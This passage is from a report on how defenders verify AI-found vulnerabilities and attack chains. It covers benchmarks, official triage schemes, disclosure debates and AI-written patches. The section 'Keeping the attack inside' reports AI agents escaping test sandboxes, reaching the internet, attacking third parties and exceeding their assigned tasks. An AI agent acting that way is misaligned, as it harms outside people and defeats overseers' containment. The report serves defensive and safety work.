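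1. The model read the description and the pages it cited. It then listed the flaw's preconditions, such as a software version, and its postconditions, which are the signs that should appear afterwards, such as a crash or a jump in processor use.
2. It decided how many containers the test required and wrote the instructions for building them.
3. The system ran the test and sent any errors back to the model, which revised its work.
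4. Automatic checks compared the final state with the expected postconditions.

The system reproduced 71 of 102 vulnerabilities, or 70%. Most needed one container, some needed two, and one flaw in a Python web framework needed three, along with some human help. When automatic checks weren't practical, the researchers checked the postconditions by hand.

The 70% is not a general success rate, because Lotfi and colleagues chose the cases for variety, used only open-source software, and excluded some flaws that depend on particular hardware. They also found significant inconsistencies in the official descriptions, and a copy built from a description with the wrong version number may not contain the flaw.

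Containers also share the kernel of the computer they run on. They suit testing a flaw in a web application, but testing a kernel flaw requires the right kernel. Wang and colleagues therefore used virtual machines, which each run their own kernel, for their Linux tasks.

Lotfi and colleagues reproduced individual flaws, even in the test with three containers. They did not test a path through a network in which each link depends on an earlier one. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, although it starts from an attack that has already happened. An AI agent receives logs from the defenders' computers and has to reconstruct what the intruder did. The benchmark has 450 cases, 132 of which involve several steps, and the logs average 531,000 characters per case.

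CyberProvenance, the researchers' own system for this task, checks its reconstruction by running it. One agent reads the logs and proposes a sequence of steps, labelling each with its technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A second agent looks up which operating system, rights and other software each technique requires, then runs a standard test of that technique on isolated virtual machines. If the steps depend on one another, the software that runs them also checks each step's requirements and extracts facts from the results of earlier steps. A third agent keeps the steps that worked and matched the logs, and revises the rest.

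Chen and colleagues measured the value of these reruns by removing them. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the underlying model, the average score for the reconstructions fell from 0.72 to 0.65 out of 1. The score for getting the steps in the right order, which counts only the correct steps before the first mistake, fell from 0.63 to 0.55. Removing the running record that the system keeps of evidence from the logs was almost as harmful, also lowering the average to 0.65. The reruns therefore help, but they don't replace careful reading of the logs.

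The virtual machines come from standard templates and are not copies of the victim's network. A successful rerun shows that a technique works on that kind of machine with those rights, but the intruder may have done something else. A failed rerun may only mean that the template lacks something the victim's machine had. The scores also measure how closely a reconstruction matches a reference answer. A defender who wants to know whether the same chain would work again needs a copy of their own network, including its accounts and connections.

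### A known flaw on a different target

A flaw confirmed in one product may also affect another. Android phones, for example, use a modified version of the Linux kernel, so a flaw in Linux may or may not be exploitable on a phone. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) sets out strict rules of evidence for deciding whether a flaw carries over.

- **The target:** Before running anything, they check that the chosen Android version contains the flawed code and no equivalent repair, that the relevant feature is on, and that using it requires no special permission.
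- **The starting point:** The test must begin in an ordinary installed app. A program that somebody starts from a developer's console or an administrator's account doesn't count.
- **The effect:** The evidence must connect what happened to the particular flaw that the Linux patch repaired. A crash counts only if its trace leads through the affected code. Other acceptable evidence includes a memory-error report specific to that flaw.
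- **The final test:** A separate evaluator runs the finished app on a freshly started virtual phone with the normal mitigations on. The agent that wrote the app has no access to this phone.

The last rule is necessary because the phone used for development is a poor copy of a real one. It gives the agent administrator access to observe the system, and the version used to reproduce the flaw has a built-in memory-error detector. Both help the agent diagnose problems, but an exploit could come to depend on them. Testing the finished app on a clean phone exposes any such dependence. Shehada and Qian also run separate trials on real phones, since a virtual phone may differ from the physical one.

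In this set-up, the agent can reach the model service and a few software repositories but can't search the web. This limits what it could attack. It also helps keep the evidence sound, because the agent can't copy a published exploit and present it as its own work.

### Keeping the attack inside

Two incidents in July 2026 showed that containment can fail. OpenAI's models left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. TechSpot reports that the agents also attacked others. In a separate test that month, agents took unauthorized action against real people and software projects, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

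In the second incident, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape the sandbox. AISI wanted the test to reflect what a capable human attacker can do, but nothing in the sandbox prevented the agents from using the access for other purposes. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

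A faulty test can also make containment harder. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions, although some agents also went too far when they had what they needed. Checking that a task is solvable therefore reduces the risk of both a breach and a misleading failure.

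AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, it reports making three changes and resuming most of its testing:

- Tighter limits on internet access. AISI now treats access as something that staff must justify for each test.
- Monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope. In July, AISI's general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after the fact.
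- A review of how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task.

OpenAI made its first changes in August. SecurityWeek reports that the company moved programs that run untrusted or AI-written code into stronger sandboxes. It also redrew its network boundaries so that an attacker who took over one program could not reach the internet or internal networks through that program alone. But in late September, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that another agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

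OpenAI then took its frontier training offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes several layers of isolation and a search for weaknesses by the company's strongest models. Those models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated from each other. These findings are good evidence that the search was serious, but they can't show that no other way out remains, just as a failed exploit can't show that software is safe.

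OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds are not directly comparable with the 2.5 hours in September because they exclude the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act. An automatic stop can shorten that delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

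OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, brings these measures together. It describes three stages for a model, which are research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release, with a review before each new stage. During research, when a model may not yet have finished its safety training, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain it. OpenAI's strongest models now test that containment continually.

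Later the same month, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published guidance for other organisations. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends limiting permissions, using short-lived passwords and keys that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Test results for GPT-6 Astra support that warning. OpenAI found that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one test. But in September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in AISI's simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Good behaviour in one test is therefore a poor substitute for a boundary the model can't cross.

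Tighter containment makes the test less realistic. An agent in an offline sandbox can't look up documentation or download tools the way a real attacker could, so the test may underestimate what an attacker with the same model could do. Testers can partly fix this by putting documentation and tools inside the sandbox.

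## Deciding what to do with a checked or half-checked chain

After a rerun in an isolated copy, a defender sometimes knows that a chain works from end to end, but the evidence is often mixed. For example, two of five links may have worked, one may have failed for unclear reasons, and the tester may not have reached the other two. The defender still has to decide whether to change a password, install a patch, shut down a service or wait for more evidence.

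### The argument for checking everything first

The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. A chain does harm only if every link works.
2. Until someone has confirmed every link, nobody knows that the chain works.
3. Every defensive step costs something, such as staff time, lost sales or a broken feature.
4. A defender shouldn't pay for protection against a threat that nobody knows to be real.

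It follows that the defender should verify the whole chain before acting.

The first premise is true of the chain in the report, but one link can belong to several chains. The retailer's five-link chain failed at link 3 because the login from link 1 only allowed viewing jobs. The password in the shared folder still lets any employee into the scheduling program, and someone may later find another way to get edit access. The second premise is true, but a defender who doesn't know whether a chain works can still estimate how likely it is to work. The third is also true, although changing one password costs far less than closing a shop.

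The fourth premise is false. People buy fire insurance without knowing that their house will burn down, because the premium is small compared with the possible loss. A defensive step that takes little time or money can be worthwhile for the same reason.

An attacker needs every link, so a defender may need to remove only one. If a tester has confirmed that the password is in the folder and works, the retailer can change it and break the chain without finding out whether links 2 to 5 hold.

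This doesn't work if an attacker has another route around the removed link. In Singhal and Ou's example, patching the web server barely protected the database, because an attacker could still come through the office computers. At the retailer, changing the password would make any other copy of the old one useless, but an attacker could still use a different working login from another folder. An employee who can already edit jobs doesn't need link 1, so to stop that employee too, the retailer would have to limit where the nightly job can put its copy.

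Some links are also too useful to remove. Staff need to log in to their machines, and the retailer presumably needs its nightly copy of customer records. The best link to remove is therefore one that a tester has confirmed, that the attacker can't easily replace and that the business can do without. Checking the rest of the chain still shows where different routes meet and how much damage an attacker could do, and it provides a test for the repair.

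### A rule for weighing the costs

A defensive step is worth taking if

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance that an attack along this route will succeed if the defender does nothing, e is the share of that risk that the step removes, L is the loss from a successful attack, and C is the cost of the step. Dividing by e × L gives the lowest chance of attack at which the step pays for itself, C / (e × L).

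The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a permanent repair will take the retailer a week, and a successful attack during that week would cost $1 million. For simplicity, assume each step removes the entire risk, so e is 1. This overstates how well the steps work, especially the public warning.

| Step | Cost | Chance of a successful attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the exposed password | $500 | 0.05% |
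| Block most staff from the scheduling program for a week | $20,000 | 2% |
| Warn customers publicly | $250,000 | 25% |
| Close the shop for a week | $400,000 | 40% |

The retailer thinks there is a 30% chance that the chain is real. If it is, there is a 20% chance that someone will use it successfully within the week. The chance of a successful attack that week is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, which justifies either of the first two steps but neither of the others.

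Even if full verification made the retailer certain that the chain was real, the chance of a successful attack would rise only to 20%, which is still too low to justify a public warning or a shutdown. Evidence that attackers were already using the chain could justify either step, for example by raising the chance to 80%.

The rule also covers alternative routes. If a second route leaves 90% of the risk in place, e falls to 0.1, and the week-long block is justified only if the chance of attack is at least 20%, up from 2%.

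If the retailer can undo a step, staff can also take it first and check the chain afterwards. Suppose a check takes one day and always gives the right answer. If the retailer leaves the program open while checking, the expected loss for that day is a seventh of 6% of $1 million, or about $8,600. Blocking access for the day costs about $2,900. If the chain turns out to be false, the retailer lifts the block and saves the cost of blocking access for the other six days. The retailer can't undo a public warning in this way once attackers have read it.

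Nobody knows p precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough because the most expensive step in the table costs 800 times as much as the cheapest. A company can misapply the rule by counting only its own losses. If customers would bear most of the harm from stolen records, L has to include that harm.

### How official schemes use evidence

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces a severity score with a short series of questions. In the guide by CISA (2022), an analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate its use, how much control it gives them, and how much the affected systems matter to essential services and the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions:

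- **Track:** repair the flaw on the normal update schedule.
- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch the flaw more closely.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and repair it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve the organisation's leaders and repair it as soon as possible.

The question about exploitation has three possible answers, and the table shows how each one changes the decision for a flaw that gives total control of highly important software but that attackers can't reliably automate.

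| Exploitation level | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | No public proof of concept and no evidence of attacks | Track\* |
| Public PoC | A published proof of concept or a well-known method of exploitation | Attend |
| Active | Reliable, credible public reports that attackers have used it | Act |

A flaw can reach "Act" only if it is being actively exploited. But some flaws reach "Attend" with no evidence of exploitation, so the method doesn't require proof of an attack before an organisation speeds up a repair. The cost rule gives roughly the same advice.

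A chain that a defender has confirmed privately stays at "None" for exploitation if nobody has published a method or used it in an attack. But the confirmation can change the answer on automation. CISA explains that a flaw that requires a login is usually hard to automate, but the login is no longer a barrier if a second unpatched flaw easily gives outsiders an account. For a flaw that gives partial control of highly important software, changing the answer on automation from no to yes moves the decision from "Track" to "Attend", even with no known exploitation.

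The guide has no "unknown" option. Analysts have to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events and revise it if the facts change. That suits a half-checked chain, as long as somebody records which answers are assumptions.

CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, to which it added the Apache Tomcat flaw. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear action that organisations can take, such as installing an update.

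Active exploitation includes failed attempts, such as a criminal's attack on a decoy machine that yields nothing of value. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept don't count, so a complete chain that an AI agent demonstrates in a sandbox would not qualify, however strong the demonstration. A path like the retailer's wouldn't qualify either, because it has no CVE identifier. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

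On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set their repair deadlines by risk, in a directive numbered BOD 26-04. It noted that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The deadlines depend on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out in full. These are the deadlines for flaws that give an attacker total control:

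| System and flaw | Not in the KEV catalogue | In the KEV catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet, attack can be automated | 3 days | 3 days, plus a search for signs of a break-in |
| Exposed, attack can't be automated | 14 days | 3 days, plus the search |
| Not exposed, attack can be automated | 60 days | 3 days, plus the search |
| Not exposed, attack can't be automated | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

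In the first row, the repair is due within three days even if nobody has ever exploited the flaw. Taking the same system off the internet extends the deadline to 60 days, so this quick, reversible step can allow time for a careful repair.

The directive assesses one flaw on one system at a time, which can understate the danger of a chain. A system counts as exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network. An internal database would normally not count, even if a defender had confirmed a chain that leads to it from a public web server. According to the table, an automatable flaw in that database could wait 60 days. The defender has good reason to act sooner on either the database or an earlier link.

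### Scoring several flaws together

CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale owned by the US non-profit FIRST, is also meant for single flaws. But FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* lets an analyst give a chain its own score, provided the analyst also lists the individual flaws and their scores. The combined score takes its ease of attack from the first flaw and its impact from the last.

In the guide's example, one flaw lets an outsider run code, with limited effects, if a user cooperates. Another gives full control but requires an account on the machine. Under the version 3.1 formula, the first scores 6.3 and the second 7.8. Together they score 8.8, because the first flaw provides the access that the second requires.

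The combined score is only as reliable as the connection between the links. If someone had scored the retailer's chain this way, the score would have combined an easy first step with a serious effect that an ordinary employee couldn't reach.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) emphasises that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. An organisation can adjust the score for current threats and its own systems. Version 4.0 added a separate field, Attack Requirements, for conditions that must hold in the vulnerable software before an attack can work.

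But version 4.0 removed an optional field called Report Confidence, which recorded how sure people were that a flaw existed. According to FIRST, analysts usually set it to "confirmed". A half-checked chain can now get the same score as a fully verified one, so the analyst has to state the evidence separately.

### Two review queues

Anthropic's dashboard for open-source vulnerabilities shows how few AI findings have passed through full review. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

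| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. They reproduce each issue, judge its severity and write a report if it is real. If the 94% confirmation rate also held for the rest, they would include nearly 30,000 more valid findings. The true number could be quite different, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity.

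About 63% of the findings reported to maintainers were sent without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these unchecked findings may contain false positives. Sending them leaves the checking to the maintainers, which makes sense if they know the software well and have time, but could overwhelm a small project.

Confirmation doesn't guarantee quick action either. About 4,100 confirmed findings are not among the 1,862 reported after review. Some may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many real bugs remain unreported because it and its partners lack capacity.

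Only 12% of reported vulnerabilities had a known patch. Maintainers didn't necessarily reject the other 88%, since many reports were recent, patches take time, and Anthropic may not know about every repair. Still, finding more flaws would do little for users of these projects unless review and repair also became faster.

The web-infrastructure company Cloudflare divides its review differently, using a series of AI agents with separate jobs. It tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories through Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations access to the model. Two of the agents described in Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) are especially relevant to checking a chain.

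In the Validate stage, an independent agent rereads the code and tries to disprove the first agent's finding. It has different instructions and can't report findings of its own. Cloudflare found that this second agent caught much of the noise that the first agent missed when reviewing its own work.

The Trace stage applies to confirmed flaws in shared libraries. For each program that uses the library, an agent checks whether data from an outside attacker can reach the flaw. The same flaw can therefore be urgent in one program and harmless in another. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage, and says models answer more accurately when asked separately whether code has a flaw and whether an attacker can reach it.

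This is one company's experience, and the company gives no figures for how many findings each stage removed or how many of those were real. The stages also rely mainly on agents reading code, which can miss a setting on the live system. But separating the questions makes it easier to see which precondition nobody has checked.

Cloudflare also argues that quick patching is not enough. Some security teams told the company that they now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. If testing a patch for unwanted side effects takes a day, they can meet that target only by skipping the tests. Cloudflare recommends barriers in front of an application and between its parts, which can break a link before the flaw is patched. The company sells such barriers and so has an interest in recommending them, but the advice follows from the one-link argument. A barrier between a web server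 and a database can stop several chains at once, including ones that nobody has found.

### The dispute over waiting

Maintainers traditionally keep a reported flaw secret until a patch is ready, a practice called an embargo. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that AI has weakened the case for embargoes. He says outside researchers once offered maintainers insight into a flaw and time to fix it before attackers knew, both of which were scarce. Now maintainers and attackers can both ask a model to find flaws. The bottleneck is deciding which findings are real, and an unknown researcher can't help much with that.

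Other maintainers have moved in the same direction. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that he was "sorely tempted" to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and so to stop handling such flaws under embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) added that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". According to a May post on the same list (Openwall, 2026), maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, seemed to agree.

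Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that a website began receiving probes for a particular kind of flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He would normally have expected this to take a few days. His own agents could also find the flaw from a rough description before the patch was public, according to a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026).

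The test with his own agents shows that a vague clue was enough in this case. The probes are weaker evidence. Their timing suggests that someone was monitoring the code repository automatically, but automated scanners search the internet constantly, and a probe doesn't show that an attack succeeded.

Valsorda and Madhavapeddy both think delay has become more dangerous, but their arguments have different implications for secrecy. Keeping a clue private until there is a fix helps maintainers if the clue makes the flaw much easier to find, but helps little if attackers could easily find every flaw unaided. Valsorda also says that attackers probably face the same triage bottleneck as defenders. This is another reason for some secrecy, because attackers can learn from a published, confirmed flaw which of their many candidates is real.

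In one case involving PHP, the language that runs much of the web, getting a flaw patched took much longer than confirming that it could be exploited. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz found the flaw with AI help on 19 August and confirmed within two days that outsiders could use it to run code on two popular website systems, Drupal and WordPress. Wiz reported its findings to PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October.

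The confirmation took two of the 63 days between discovery and patch. Another 28 passed between the report and the acknowledgement. Skipping the confirmation would have saved little time and left the PHP team with weaker evidence that the reports were urgent. Secrecy also failed before the patch was ready. Willison (2026) wrote that exploits had been circulating since the previous night because of a leak in the disclosure process.

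Maintainers have strong reason to confirm a chain carefully before publishing a patch, because the patch gives clues about the flaw, as Codex's results on *CyberBinGym* showed. A hasty patch that only partly fixes the flaw shows attackers where to look while leaving users exposed. Someone who only runs the software has less reason to wait, since restricting access to a server usually reveals nothing publicly about the flaw.

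A maintainer can still acknowledge a report, restrict the affected feature on systems they control and begin a repair while someone else tests the remaining links. Valsorda sees that testing as the scarce resource, so his argument supports spending more effort on it. It gives less support to waiting a month to act on a confirmed report.

### Checking that the repair works

Testers also need to check a patch as carefully as the attack. Cloudflare let models write some of its patches and found that a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on.

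*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes a larger test from the password-manager company 1Password. The test used six serious vulnerabilities published between March and May 2026, including flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Each required a repair in several places. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the source code but did not let them look up the official patches.

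The researchers varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information about each flaw and the working method. The model either wrote a patch in one attempt, revised it with help from a checking tool, or explored freely. With nine sets of instructions, three methods and 20 repetitions, each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability. The total across all models and vulnerabilities was 6,480 patches, of which the researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official repair.

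1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the overall results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the figures for patches that added a new vulnerability. The figure for patches that only failed to fix the flaw comes from subtraction.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw with no unwanted changes | 26.0% |
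| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.4% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

New vulnerabilities were therefore fairly rare, and the most common failure was leaving the old one open. Even the 46.1% in the first two rows included many weak repairs. More than a third of them blocked a route to the dangerous operation without making the operation safe. In one case, the models often filtered certain characters out of a user's input, when the correct repair was to replace the unsafe component that processed it.

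A repair of this kind can pass the most obvious test, which is to rerun the original proof of concept, because the patch blocks that particular input. A different input may still work, so the alternative-route problem can also occur within a single link.

With carefully checked guidance, 31% of patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the repair. Confirming the explanation as well as the attack could double the chance of a good patch. For a maintainer who has already verified a report, the 31% is a better guide than the 26% average, which depends partly on how much wrong information the researchers chose to include.

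The study has other limits. It tested thousands of patches but covered only six flaws, and success rates varied considerably between them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult repairs, so the models would probably do better on a typical one-line bug. They also used default settings and cost limits, and 1Password reports later feedback that these constraints may have held the models back. Newer models may also do better.

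The grading was also largely automatic. The model that wrote a patch graded it afresh, as did the other model, and Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two results. Human reviewers looked at disagreements between the models. This reduces the effect of a model favouring its own work, but both models could miss the same fault.

An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic checks. At a 26% success rate, a maintainer would need about four attempts for each clean patch, or roughly $8 to $11, plus the cost of finding out which of the four is clean. In its response to the study, Anthropic recommended running patches to test them instead of only reading them, and leaving the final decision to experts in the software.

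For a chain, such a test has to show that the original attack and variations using the same flaw fail at the repaired link, and that the program's ordinary features still work. Testers should also try any other route to the effect that link provided, such as the online shop's outdated administrator page. Somebody also has to confirm that the live system is running the repaired version.
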